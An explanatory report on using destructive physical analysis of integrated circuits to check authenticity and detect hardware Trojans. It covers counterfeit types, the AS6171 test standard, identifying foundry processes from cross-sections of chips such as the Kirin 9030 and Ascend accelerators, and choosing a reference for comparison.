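# Destructive analysis of integrated circuits to verify authenticity and integrity

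## What a chip contains and what destructive analysis is asked to show

Destructive analysis is a way of checking an integrated circuit, or chip, by taking it apart. A laboratory opens the chip's package, exposes the circuit inside and photographs it with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which forms an image by scanning a focused electron beam across a surface. Analysts then compare the images with the chip's design or with another chip. Many of the techniques come from failure analysis, where engineers use them to find out why a part broke. Commercial firms also use them to study other companies' products, and government agencies and defense contractors use them to check whether a chip is genuine and whether anyone has tampered with its circuit.

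The analysis destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a few parts from a delivery this way. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that X-ray and infrared imaging leave the chip intact and could in theory check every part, but so far they either need a synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays) or cannot resolve fine enough detail. Electrical testing is cheaper, but it covers only the inputs the tester tries, and a malicious circuit can stay inactive through all of them.

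### The parts of a chip, from the outside in

The black or metal-topped object on a circuit board is the package, which protects what is inside and carries the electrical connections to the board. Most packages are plastic, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware; others are ceramic or metal. The package contains the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. An advanced package may hold several dies under a single metal lid, in which case an analyst has to decide which of them to examine.

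A die is a flat stack of layers. The transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, lie at the bottom, in and just above the silicon. A digital die has hundreds of thousands to billions of them. The metal layers sit above the transistors, and each is a sheet of fine wires embedded in insulating material. Vertical metal connections called vias join the wires of one layer to those of the next. The connections between the lowest metal layer and the transistors are called contacts, although papers on image-based inspection often call them vias too.

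Design software assembles a digital circuit from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of small logic functions such as an inverter or a NAND gate (which outputs 0 only when all of its inputs are 1). It places the cells in rows and fills the gaps with filler cells, which have no logic function. Filler cells are the obvious place to hide added logic, but they look different from logic cells, which contain vias. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues photographed dies from the underside and looked for vias where the design had filler. Vias there would mean that someone had added logic.

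The same team examined chips from four technology nodes, which are manufacturing generations with names such as 28 nm (a label that no longer equals any single dimension on the chip). On the 90 nm chip, the team examined about 2.1 square millimeters containing some 454,000 cells. On the 28 nm chip, less than one square millimeter contained almost 1.5 million cells, about seven times as many in the same area, so each cell is correspondingly smaller under the microscope.

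### How a design becomes a delivered part

Few companies that design advanced chips also make them. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for the German federal cybersecurity agency Cyberagentur, follows a design through each company that handles it. The design changes form several times along the way.

The owner of the design starts from a specification and describes the circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog, which reads much like computer code. Other vendors usually supply some blocks of that description. Software then translates the description into a netlist, which lists the circuit's logic gates and the connections between them. A netlist has no geometry, so the next step, placement and routing, gives every cell a position and every connection a path. The owner may do this work or hand it to an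 external design house, which typically also adds wiring and registers for testing the finished chip. The result is a layout file, usually in GDSII format, which holds the chip's shapes layer by layer.

The layout file goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips from other companies' designs. The file is used to make masks, the patterned plates through which the foundry projects the shapes of each layer onto wafers. Wafers are large discs of silicon, each holding many dies. After a first round of tests, the wafers are sawn into separate dies. The foundry or a separate packaging company encloses the dies, an assembler mounts the parts on boards, and the finished equipment reaches its user, often through a distributor or a company that sells it under another brand.

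The design house and the foundry both have the layout file, but the buyer has only a sealed package. A buyer who wants to compare a chip with its layout therefore needs a supplier's cooperation, and will prefer the file as it left the design house because the foundry's copy may already contain the change the buyer is looking for.

Someone could interfere with a chip at many points between design and delivery. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalog of threats to application-specific integrated circuits (chips designed for one purpose), sorted into 18 categories, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus, a company that designs chip technology, says the accompanying guidance covers design requirements, design software, bought-in design blocks, netlists, wafer manufacturing, testing, wafer sawing, packaging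 and delivery. The guidance mainly addresses packages with one die, so packages with several, which are common among AI accelerators, fall outside its primary scope.

Some of these attacks require little access. Dorschel and colleagues describe an outsider who intercepts the layout file or breaks into the foundry's submission portal, and a foundry employee who can open intermediate files. Either could, without accomplices, replace one standard cell with another from the same library, and the foundry would manufacture the altered design as usual.

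In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) hold that an adversary can insert a malicious circuit into a chip only before packaging, during design, integration of the blocks or manufacturing. Sisejkovic and colleagues use a broader classification that also includes assembly and packaging. The two views are compatible if the package contains several dies, since an assembler could swap or add a die without redrawing any circuits. Once the package is closed, the realistic threat is substitution of the whole part. Rekhi and colleagues note that one steady source of substitutes is discarded chips, which return to the market in new hardware, with poorer quality and performance.

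### Authenticity and integrity

Substitution raises the question of authenticity, which is whether the part is the claimed product, from the claimed maker and manufactured in the claimed process. Alteration raises the separate question of integrity, which is whether the circuit on the die matches the intended design.

Suppose a data-center operator buys network switch chips from a distributor during a shortage. The markings name the current model, but the die inside could be an older one that somebody pulled from scrapped equipment and relabeled. Such a chip is not authentic, even though its circuit may be unaltered. Now suppose the same operator buys AI accelerators directly from the vendor, made by the right foundry in the right process. While the design was on its way to the foundry, somebody changed a few cells in the block that checks the digital signature on the chip's firmware, so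 the check now accepts one particular forged signature. These accelerators are authentic, but their integrity has been compromised.

The questions also take different amounts of work to answer. An analyst can often recognize the wrong die from its overall arrangement, its markings and a few measurements. To find three altered cells, the analyst has to image every cell in the area of concern at a resolution high enough to distinguish cell types. Anyone commissioning an analysis should therefore specify which question they want answered, because a laboratory can truthfully report that a part is genuine without having looked for alterations.

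Field programmable gate arrays are chips whose logic the customer configures after purchase. NSA's guidance for them, *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), puts malicious counterfeits and changes that an adversary makes to the chip family during its design under separate threat headings. Physical inspection is one of the countermeasures for counterfeits. The only countermeasure for design changes is to call in the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a federation of US defense laboratories.

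### What a hardware Trojan is

Integrity checks are meant to find hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit. Sisejkovic and colleagues add that the change must be intentional, since otherwise it is an ordinary fault, and stealthy enough to pass tests. They count removing or bypassing logic as well as adding it.

A Trojan has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the event that sets it off, for example a rare input, a certain number of clock cycles, a sensor reading or a radio signal. The payload is the harm it does, such as leaking a secret key, stopping the chip or wearing it out early. One of the study's examples is a change to a processor's instruction decoder that halts all execution after a particular sequence of instructions. To build it, the attacker must know what the processor does, where the decoder sits and what the processor will control. Someone without that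 knowledge could still add a gate that inverts a randomly chosen wire under some condition, but they could not predict the effect, and the condition might never arise.

Researchers have built many Trojans, some of them in silicon. At the start of 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed case outside the laboratory. They mention that some people blamed a Trojan when a Syrian radar failed to warn of an airstrike, but this remains speculation. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because few buyers look for Trojans and, as the researchers note, a company that found one might well keep quiet to protect its business.

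Trojans can be very small. To imitate them, Puschner and colleagues made ten changes to each of their four chips, for a total of 40 changed cells among 3.4 million, or about one in 85,000. A human inspector won't find those by browsing, so an integrity check relies heavily on comparison with a reference.

### The assumption that the design is benign

A comparison can only show that a chip differs from its reference. If the reference is the layout file, the analyst has to assume that the file is clean. Puschner and colleagues state this assumption in their threat model, which allows for malicious changes at the foundry or in transport and treats every other step as free of Trojans. Dorschel and colleagues adopt the same assumption and note that it excludes untrustworthy employees at the design house, subverted design software and malicious blocks from outside vendors.

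A backdoor already in the design will therefore go undetected. The foundry manufactures it as designed, the images match the layout file at every cell, and the analyst correctly reports no differences. A data-center operator's accelerator vendor is usually also the design house, so a clean result gives the operator evidence about the foundry and the transport but almost none about the vendor.

This may leave out the larger part of the risk. Rekhi and colleagues rate the threat of Trojan insertion on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the designer, the integrator and the manufacturer are all working together. The rating falls to 8 if only the designer and integrator are involved, and to 6 if only the integrator and manufacturer are. They consider a malicious designer more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer because designers know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that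 testers will almost never hit, whereas a manufacturer has to add hardware to the layout, which makes the Trojan easier to detect.

These ratings are judgments that rank severity without giving probabilities. Part of the reasoning is open to challenge, because the cell exchange that Dorschel and colleagues describe adds no hardware, and some such exchanges are invisible in the images they studied. The ranking is still plausible, and a buyer who worries about the designer also needs other methods. Sisejkovic and colleagues list several that apply before manufacture, including formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design against stated properties. The buyer can also reconstruct the netlist from the images and study what the circuit does, but this takes much more effort.

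### The course of an analysis

Analysts first choose a reference, which may be a layout file, a trusted chip or simply another sample. They open the package and expose the circuit, either by stripping the die's layers from the top one at a time or by removing silicon from the underside until they reach the transistors. They then photograph the area of interest under a microscope as a grid of small overlapping tiles, and software stitches the tiles into one large picture and aligns it with the reference. The software compares the two cell by cell or wire by wire and flags every mismatch. Most flags may be harmless, caused by a speck of dust or a blurred tile, so people have to check them and sometimes image the spot again or prepare a second sample. Because the analysis destroys the few chips it examines, the buyer must use the findings to infer something about the chips still in the racks.

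## Checking that a part is genuine by identifying its die and manufacturing process

An examiner can often identify a die with only an ordinary light microscope. If doubt remains about who manufactured it, the examiner can cut a thin slice through the die to measure its transistors and wires, whose dimensions differ from one foundry's process to another's.

### Kinds of counterfeit

SAE International publishes AS6171, a test standard for detecting counterfeit electronic parts. *SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022), a briefing by the chair of the committee responsible for the standard, lists seven types of counterfeit. Recycled parts are discarded chips resold as new. Remarked parts carry a false label, such as a later date or a higher grade. Overproduced parts are chips that a foundry makes beyond the customer's order and sells itself. Defective or out-of-spec parts are sold despite failing to meet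 the maker's specification. Clones are unauthorized copies of a design. Parts sold with forged documents also count as counterfeit. Tampered parts contain deliberate alterations, such as hardware Trojans.

The types overlap, because a recycled part usually needs a new label before anyone will buy it as new. Counterfeiters sand the old marking off the package, apply a fresh coating and print a new marking on it. Recycled parts make up more than 80% of all counterfeits, according to *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance*, a set of University of Florida lecture slides (Tehranipoor, 2018). A recycled part contains a genuine die, so opening the part to identify its die may not reveal that it is counterfeit.

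### What an examiner reads from an opened part

Examiners usually X-ray the part before opening the package. The X-ray shows whether the package contains a die, and the die's size and position, which helps the laboratory avoid damaging it. They then remove the package material and photograph the whole part and the die, using magnifications that reach at least 500 times for the die. According to Tehranipoor, they record the maker's name and logo, the die's own part number, the year of design, the type of bonds and the identification number of the masks used to pattern the die.

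The part number on the die often differs from the one on the package, so the examiner needs a genuine part or the maker's help to interpret it. A die design year earlier than the package's date code is normal, because makers sell the same design for years, but a genuine part cannot have a later design year.

The connections between the die and its package can also help identify a part. In many packages, thin bond wires run from pads at the edge of the die to the package, while high-performance chips mostly use an array of solder bumps across the face of the die. The die's design sets the positions of the pads and bumps, so a counterfeiter cannot change them by relabeling the part. Das (2026), in *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, shows X-rays of a genuine AD826 amplifier chip and of a counterfeit that appears to be an assembly reject from another company, Elantec.

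Die size alone may not be enough to identify a chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, compared the die of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with that of its predecessor, the Kirin 9020, and found almost the same area. But the newer die has four mid-sized processor cores where the older one has three, and six graphics units where the older one has four. An examiner could therefore tell the two apart using a labeled photograph of each die, but not by measuring their size.

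Differences between parts in the same delivery deserve attention even when the examiner has no genuine part for comparison. Tehranipoor describes five samples that looked alike on the outside except for scratches. X-rays showed that one had a different die and bond wires. That sample also lacked a connection that the examiners took to be the ground wire, and they thought the part might be of another grade.

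A mismatch of this kind is not always fraud. SMT007 Magazine reports a case in which packages sold as the same memory chip contained two different dies. The maker might have moved to a smaller version of the die, so the difference alone proved nothing. However, the date codes indicated that the die and the metal frame under it came from a part that was two years older and a different revision, which suggested counterfeiting. Genuine units of the same product can also contain parts from different suppliers. Ahmad and Wagner bought versions of the Kirin 9030 with 16 GB of memory and found Samsung memory in some and memory from the Chinese maker CXMT in others.

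### Which counterfeits the die gives away

Opening the part works best for detecting substitution. If the package contains another company's die, an older model or no die at all, a single look inside may be enough to tell. PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors who accredit test laboratories, treats a completely different die as sufficient evidence of counterfeiting by itself. Most other signs have to be weighed together.

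Identifying the die reveals remarking only if the new label belongs to a part with a different die. Makers often sell one die in several grades, which they sort by testing the finished parts. A commercial-grade part relabeled as military-grade may therefore contain the correct die, and only electrical tests, for example across the full temperature range, would expose the false label. Defective parts diverted from the maker's scrap also contain the correct die, so only electrical tests would expose them unless the defect is visible.

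How a clone differs from the original depends on how it was copied. If the counterfeiter studied the original and redrew it, the layout will be different. A counterfeiter who stole the layout file can reproduce the whole layout, including the logo, but may have used another foundry, in which case the manufacturing process will not match.

Identifying the die and manufacturing process does not expose recycled or overproduced parts. A recycled part has the right die from the right foundry, and the evidence of earlier use is in sanding marks, re-tinned leads and the electrical effects of aging. An overproduced part comes from the same masks and production line as the legitimate ones, so it may not differ from them physically. A buyer who suspects overproduction needs the maker's production records.

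### Where opening the part fits in AS6171

The base document of AS6171, SAE's *Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2018), applies to parts from brokers and independent distributors, and to other parts that the buyer cannot trace back to the maker. It excludes parts that come directly from a trustworthy authorized supplier with full traceability. The switch chips bought from an independent distributor during a shortage would fall under it, and the accelerators bought from their vendor normally would not. SAE states that "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic", because only an unbroken chain of custody back to the maker can do that. When a part passes, a laboratory that follows the standard therefore reports only that it found no evidence of counterfeiting.

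The amount of testing depends on risk. According to Azarian, the buyer scores three things: how likely the supplier is to deliver a counterfeit, what the product would lose if the part failed, and how bad a failure of the whole product would be. The buyer adjusts the score for the part's scarcity and any earlier problem reports. The adjusted score falls into one of five tiers, from very low to critical. Each tier has a target for how confidently the tests should detect a list of 69 defects, such as ghost markings, wrong materials and broken bond wires.

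If nobody gives the laboratory a risk tier, the moderate tier applies. For complex active parts such as processors, its sample test set has ten items:

- five external inspections, covering the general condition of the full lot, a closer look at a sample, remarking, resurfacing and dimensions
- two X-ray fluorescence tests, which identify the materials of the leads and other parts
- a two-dimensional X-ray image
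- an electrical test at room temperature
- an internal inspection after opening the package, which the standard calls delid/decapsulation physical analysis

The target for this tier is 65% confidence in detecting the listed defects, which does not mean that a passing lot has a 65% chance of being genuine. Azarian says the field still needs unbiased data on how well the tests work, so the confidence values behind the target are partly judgment.

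Sources disagree about the risk tier at which parts must be opened. In the trade article *FutureProofing DDPA*, Hook gives moderate risk and above, which agrees with Azarian's test set. Tehranipoor's slides, which may be based on a draft, start one tier lower. A buyer who wants some low-risk parts opened should specify that in the order.

Opening a part may involve less inspection than the buyer expects. In Tehranipoor's version of the scheme, the only internal inspection step required at every tier, from low to critical, is photographing the die under a light microscope. Examining the die with a scanning electron microscope and removing layers to inspect the metal are compulsory only at the critical tier. The laboratory also sets aside only three parts from a sample of 119 for solvent tests, lead analysis and finally decapsulation.

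SAE's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Delid/Decapsulation Physical Analysis Test Methods* (2016) warns against confusing delid/decapsulation physical analysis with destructive physical analysis under the US military standard MIL-STD-1580. The MIL-STD-1580 procedure also takes parts apart, but it is meant to find quality problems, so it could fail a badly made genuine part and pass a well-made counterfeit.

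SAE published revision A of the base document on 18 April 2018. Das reported in April 2026 that it was still in force and that a full update was in progress. The committee had finished voting on a new version of the decapsulation sheet in March 2025, but was holding it back to release it with other revised documents. By June 2026 the University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) included a course on the impact of the 2026 updates. The changes Azarian had announced include coverage of tampered parts, a modified sampling plan and the addition of cross-sections to the decapsulation sheet. Because the revisions differ, a contract should specify which one applies.

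### Identifying a process from a cross-section

For a cross-section, the laboratory cuts a slice through the die from top to bottom and looks at it from the side. An SEM can measure the larger structures. For the smallest, laboratories use a transmission electron microscope (TEM), which sends its beam through a slice thin enough for electrons to pass. Detectors can also identify the chemical elements in the sample from the X-rays it emits under the beam.

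The most useful measurement is pitch, the distance from one feature to the next in a repeating row. Analysts measure the pitch of the gates, which switch the transistors, and of the wires in each metal layer. In the advanced chips discussed here, current flows through upright fins of silicon with the gate wrapped over them, so analysts also measure the spacing, height and shape of the fins. Other evidence includes standard cell height, via size and where the contact meets the gate.

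These dimensions can identify a foundry because its customers do not choose most of them. Ahmad and Wagner note that the process and the cell library generally fix the pitches of the lower metal layers, while the upper layers vary with the design. For example, the Kirin 9030 has fine wiring up to its eleventh layer, whereas the Helio G99, a small phone chip, has a pitch of 850 nm by its ninth. Measurements of the lower layers, near the transistors, are therefore more useful for identifying where a chip was made.

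Ahmad and Wagner used the Helio G99 as their example of N6, a process of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, makes the Kirin 9030 in a process it calls N+3, the successor to its N+2. The table gives the dimensions in nanometers. Several values for N+2, and the M1 and M3 values for N6, were calculated from the percentages and ratios in their article. M0 is the lowest metal layer, and M1 to M3 are the layers above it.

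| Dimension (nm) | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| M0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | 40 |

No single row of the table is enough to identify the process. Gate pitch cannot distinguish N+3 from N6, and M3 cannot distinguish N+3 from N+2. Some differences are also too small to measure reliably. Ahmad and Wagner measured the M2 pitch of the N6 chip at about 43 nm instead of the expected 40 or so, probably because the wires in that spot were sparse. The M1 row is much more useful. SMIC places three M1 wires for every two gates and TSMC's N6 places one per gate, so their M1 pitches differ by 19 nm, which is too much to be measurement error.

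Transistor shape is further evidence of which process made a chip. The fins in the SMIC chip were about 9.5 times as tall as they were wide, compared with 7.8 times in the TSMC chip, and their tops were less rounded. SMIC also puts the gate contact directly above the working part of the transistor, while TSMC's N6 puts it to one side. The contact position is a yes-or-no difference, but the fin figures come from a few cuts, and Ahmad and Wagner advise treating the absolute numbers as approximate.

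### The Kirin 9030

The Kirin 9030 is a good test of the method because its foundry, SMIC, had published no roadmap to check against. When Huawei began selling the chip in its Mate 80 phones, observers disagreed about whether it used a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. In December 2025, the Canadian chip-teardown firm TechInsights measured the chip's structures and identified the process as N+3 in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*. It described N+3 as a scaled-down development of SMIC's 7 nm class that is still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

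Identifying a manufacturing process takes more than measuring its dimensions. Here the analysts could see that the process resembled SMIC's N+2 with most dimensions reduced. A laboratory that had never examined an N+2 chip would have had the same measurements but much less idea which process had produced the chip.

TechInsights followed with *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), a report on structure and materials based on SEM and TEM images. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* went further and reconstructed the sequence of manufacturing steps and the full set of masks. A buyer checking whether a part is genuine does not need this reconstruction. It is useful to competitors and governments, who want to know how SMIC manages without the extreme ultraviolet machines that US-led export controls prevent it from getting.

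Ahmad and Wagner published their measurements in June 2026 as the first public report from a new laboratory at SemiAnalysis, a research company. They also identify the process as N+3, which is useful support but not a blind confirmation, because TechInsights had announced its answer six months earlier. Outsiders benefit mainly because the SemiAnalysis measurements are public, whereas TechInsights reserves its detailed measurements for its customers.

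A chip's minimum pitch is useful for identifying its manufacturing process, but not for ranking that process against others. The best-known measurement of SMIC's N+3 chip is its smallest pitch, 32.5 nm at M0. The minimum for Intel's newest process, 18A, is 36 nm in Panther Lake processors. Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison cherry-picked. Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the die, which leaves more room for signals on the front, so the wires there don't need to be as tightly spaced. N+3 has 38% fewer transistors per square millimeter than the high-density version of 18A.

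The images also show that the widths of SMIC's M0 wires alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with a technique that produces fine lines by turning each printed line into four. The wider spacing of M1 and M2 is consistent with turning each line into two. Ahmad and Wagner do not claim to tell from a cross-section which wavelength of light printed a given layer.

### Tracing Ascend dies to their foundry

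Teardowns of Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators have contradicted earlier beliefs about who made them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* cites earlier reports that SMIC made the Ascend 910B on its second-generation 7 nm process. In October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of the accelerators and found a 910B made by TSMC. This information came from unnamed people who knew of an unpublished report, and the finding may concern only one device.

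The evidence for the next model, the Ascend 910C, is firmer because it comes from TechInsights itself, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The firm examined multiple samples, concluded that TSMC made the dies, and also found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older generation of high-bandwidth memory.

So the method works on large AI accelerators, at least for identifying who made the die. The result applies only to the samples examined. Bloomberg Law refers only to "at least some" of Huawei's processors, and a company with access to two foundries can sell dies from both under one product name. A buyer who relies on a particular foundry should have parts from several deliveries examined.

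### What a correct process and floor plan leave open

A cross-section covers very little of a die. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimeters, which would make a square die about 12 mm across. Many of the slices in which Ahmad and Wagner measured cells and wires show a field 562.5 nm wide, enough for about ten gates side by side. It is also hard to know where a cut has landed. Ahmad and Wagner aimed one at graphics logic, saw a strange arrangement of fins, and learned only from elemental analysis that they had hit a neighboring block of memory. These limits hardly matter for identifying a process, because the same dimensions repeat all over the die, but a cross-section could easily miss a gate that was altered in one place.

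The floor plan covers the whole die, but too coarsely to reveal small circuit changes. The smallest processor cores in Huawei's Kirin 9030 do 14% more integer work per clock cycle than those in the Kirin 9020. Ahmad and Wagner take this as a sign that the designers changed the circuit as well as shrinking it, but they could not see any such change in the die photograph. If a redesign that alters measured performance is not visible at this scale, a photograph of the blocks cannot show three exchanged cells.

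Identifying the manufacturing process does not help against an attacker who works at the genuine foundry or alters the layout file on its way there, because the tampered die will still have the right pitches, materials, fins and logo.

Finding such changes requires examining the circuit itself. Ganji, Forte and colleagues, in *The Power of IC Reverse Engineering for Hardware Trust and Assurance*, call this "the only foolproof way" to detect tampering by a foundry. That claim is too strong, because some exchanges of cells do not show in the images. AS6171 has a separate sheet for this work, SAE's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Design Recovery Test Methods* (2016), which covers removing layers, imaging, and either comparing the images or recovering the design from them. The committee has also balloted a sheet on netlist assurance, the checking of a recovered netlist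 for unwanted behavior. Design recovery is not in the default test set for moderate risk, so a buyer who wants it has to request it specifically.

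## Choosing what to compare the chip with

An examiner can compare a suspect chip with the designer's layout file, a chip that a laboratory has already verified, or a second sample of the same product. The examiner can also recover a netlist from the chip and check it against a specification. These references differ in who can supply them and which alterations they reveal.

### The designer's layout file

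The most direct reference is the layout file, which normally only the design house and the foundry have. If the images match the design house's copy, nobody visibly changed the circuit after it left the design house, at least in the areas the laboratory examined.

A mismatch between the chip and the layout file does not show which of them is wrong. In their experiment, Puschner and colleagues changed the layout files instead of the silicon, because the comparison gives the same result either way. In a real inspection, a corrupted or outdated file can make a sound chip look altered.

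### A trusted chip

The reference can also be another chip that the examiner has good reason to trust, often called a golden chip. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) describes a method in which the examiner thins the trusted and suspect chips from the underside and photographs them with an SEM. Software compares the two pictures and marks suspicious areas on a map. Both pictures show real silicon, so both include rounded corners and other normal effects of manufacturing.

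In most cases no trusted chip is available, according to a study by Sisejkovic and colleagues for Cyberagentur. A laboratory can create the equivalent by comparing one chip with its layout file. This destroys the chip, but the laboratory can keep the images and compare later chips with them, so the vendor has to disclose its layout only once for each revision of the design. Any mistake in the first analysis carries over to later ones. For example, if the laboratory overlooked an altered cell, every later chip with the same alteration will match the images.

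### A second sample

Anyone who can buy two parts can compare them with each other. A match shows that the two dies have the same circuit, but not that it is the intended one. If somebody altered the layout file before the foundry made the masks, every die will have the alteration and the samples will still match. The research company Flashbots raises this problem in *ZTEE*, its proposal for verifiable chip supply chains, and concludes that examiners need a reference they can trace to a design open to audit.

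Comparing samples can still reveal changes that affect only some chips, such as a substituted die, a second set of masks or tampering aimed at one customer. The samples should therefore have histories that differ as much as possible. A data-center operator that fears being targeted could compare an accelerator from its own delivery with one that an unrelated company bought elsewhere. If the two differ, the operator still has to find out which one is wrong, or whether the vendor changed the design between them.

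### A specification

A specification describes what the circuit should do, so the examiner must first recover the netlist from the images. Software can then try to prove mathematically that the netlist and the specification describe the same behavior, which is called an equivalence check. If the specification is independent of the layout, the check can expose a backdoor that the designer drew into the layout, which a comparison with the layout file would miss.

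The check needs a formal description, which the designer usually does not share. Cyberagentur's study found commercial and open-source tools for comparing a hardware-language description with a netlist, but only research papers on comparing it with a higher-level specification. If the description leaves the circuit's behavior undefined in some state, an attacker can use that state for malicious logic and the circuit will still pass the check, because the two descriptions count as equivalent.

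Most buyers have only a data sheet, which lists a chip's functions without ruling out others. Rather than compare the recovered netlist with the data sheet, they can test it for particular properties. Information flow analysis, for example, can prove that a secret key never reaches an untrusted output. The buyer has to know which properties matter, and a proof covers only the properties tested.

A specification can also state a chip's performance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how states could check each other's compliance with limits on AI, notes that a designer might understate what its chips can do. Inspectors could estimate a new chip's performance by comparing it with known ones, or scan the circuit to work out how many operations it performs per clock cycle.

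### Why the layout file is not a picture of the chip

Even an untampered chip differs from its layout file, so an examiner who expects an exact match will flag harmless differences everywhere.

Some of the differences arise when the mask team turns the layout into masks. Three engineers at the chipmaker Freescale describe this step in Design & Reuse's *Mebes Data Verification*. The mask team combines layers (ten layout layers into a single mask in the engineers' example), enlarges or shrinks shapes, and scales the drawing. It also adds optical corrections, small changes at edges and corners that compensate for how light distorts fine shapes during printing. These corrections bring the printed shape closer to the drawn one, so an examiner should normally compare the chip with the drawn layout, not the mask data. Corners that are square in the layout file will still be rounded on the chip.

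The article also describes a check done before the masks are made, in which the mask team has the design team repeat the processing on its own copy of the layout and compare the results. A buyer can ask about this check, and a vendor that kept the records can show that the mask data agreed with its layout at that point. The records do not cover anything the foundry did afterward.

Chips also contain fill, extra shapes placed in otherwise empty areas. Foundries need each layer to have a fairly even density so that polishing leaves it flat. The design house does not always draw these shapes. The University of Chicago's *Exporting to GDSII Format in MOSIS Design Process* tells designers to leave two layers unfilled because the IBM process will fill them. A guide from MOSIS, a service that arranges small production runs, describes generating fill according to each foundry's rules. Where a foundry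 required grounded fill, MOSIS added a stack of layers, including contacts and vias. An examiner who treats vias in an empty area as a sign of added logic could mistake such fill for a Trojan. Both guides concern old processes, but examiners of current chips also need to know who added the fill and when.

The ready-made blocks in a design are another source of differences. Placement and routing software works with an abstract view of each cell, which gives its pins and the areas that wires must avoid, as teaching slides from UMBC explain. Siemens' *Flexible data handling options enhance chip finishing productivity in tapeout flows* describes merging the full drawings of the blocks into the chip layout as part of the final work before submission. Design & Reuse mentions a chip with 303 blocks from five vendors, so there can be many to merge. A file exported before the merge has empty outlines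 where the chip has circuits. If the foundry inserts its own blocks after submission, even the design house may not have their contents.

Designs also change during production. Designers often correct an error with a metal fix, which alters only a few wiring layers (Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault, 2018, *Layout-database file control*). This saves the cost of new masks for the other layers and lets the foundry use wafers on which it has already made the transistors. Two genuine revisions can therefore have identical transistors but different wiring. An examiner who has the file for the wrong revision will not notice the mistake by comparing only the transistors, and may take the correction for tampering when comparing the wiring.

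Manufacturing varies slightly from die to die and across each die. Wires are a little wider in one place than in another, and their edges are rough. The comparison has to allow for this variation and still detect deliberate changes.

### Requesting the right file and fixing its identity

The Freescale engineers warn that the mask team may pick up the wrong file when a design team has released the same layout several times. An examiner faces the same risk, often years later. The request to the design house should cover:

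- the final layout file exactly as the design house sent it to the foundry, with all the blocks it had merged
- the revision that matches the mask identification on the die, and a list of the layers that changed between revisions
- a key that links the file's layer numbers to physical layers, and the scale factor between the drawing and the chip
- a list of the blocks and fill that the foundry or mask team added later, with their shapes if possible

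An analyst who requests the submitted file should receive everything the designers drew. GlobalFoundries' *Essential Tapeout Checklist*, for example, requires customers to submit all drawn and designer-generated layers.

The design house can record a cryptographic hash of the file, a short value that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single bit produces a different hash. If the design house gives the hash to the buyer or another outside party before sending the file to the foundry, the laboratory can later confirm that it received the same file. A simple checksum, the kind used to catch transmission errors, is not enough because, as Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault point out, it is easy to create two different files with the same checksum.

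An ordinary hash of a GDSII file depends on everything in the file, not just the geometry. Opening the file in design software and saving it without edits can change the hash, because the file also contains dates and lists its cells in arbitrary order. The design house should therefore archive the original file untouched and make working copies from it.

Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault, who work for the layout software company XYALIS, propose a signature calculated from the outlines of the shapes, which would stay the same when the file format changes. It would contain a separate hash for each layer and window of the layout, so it could show where two versions differ without revealing the design. This would help an examiner confirm that a metal fix changed only the expected layers. Neither kind of hash can replace the layout, because no photograph of a chip reproduces the drawn shapes exactly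 enough to yield the same value. A hash also doesn't show that the file was clean when the design house recorded it.

### Options for a buyer without the layout

An AI company or cloud operator that buys accelerators normally has no layout file, and its vendor may not be free to provide one. Foundries give designers a process design kit, which contains the building blocks and rules for a manufacturing process. Flashbots explains that the confidentiality agreements for these kits also cover layout files made with them. The operator may therefore need the foundry's consent as well as the vendor's. If the accelerator contains memory from another company, that memory has a separate layout with a different owner.

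The simplest arrangement is for the vendor to run the comparison, because the layout then stays in-house. The operator has to trust the vendor to use the right file, work competently and report what it finds. A vendor has good reason to look for tampering by its foundry, but also a commercial reason not to disclose any it finds. Flashbots points out that nothing in destructive analysis ties the images to a particular chip. The operator should at least choose the parts itself and have someone present while the vendor's laboratory opens and photographs them.

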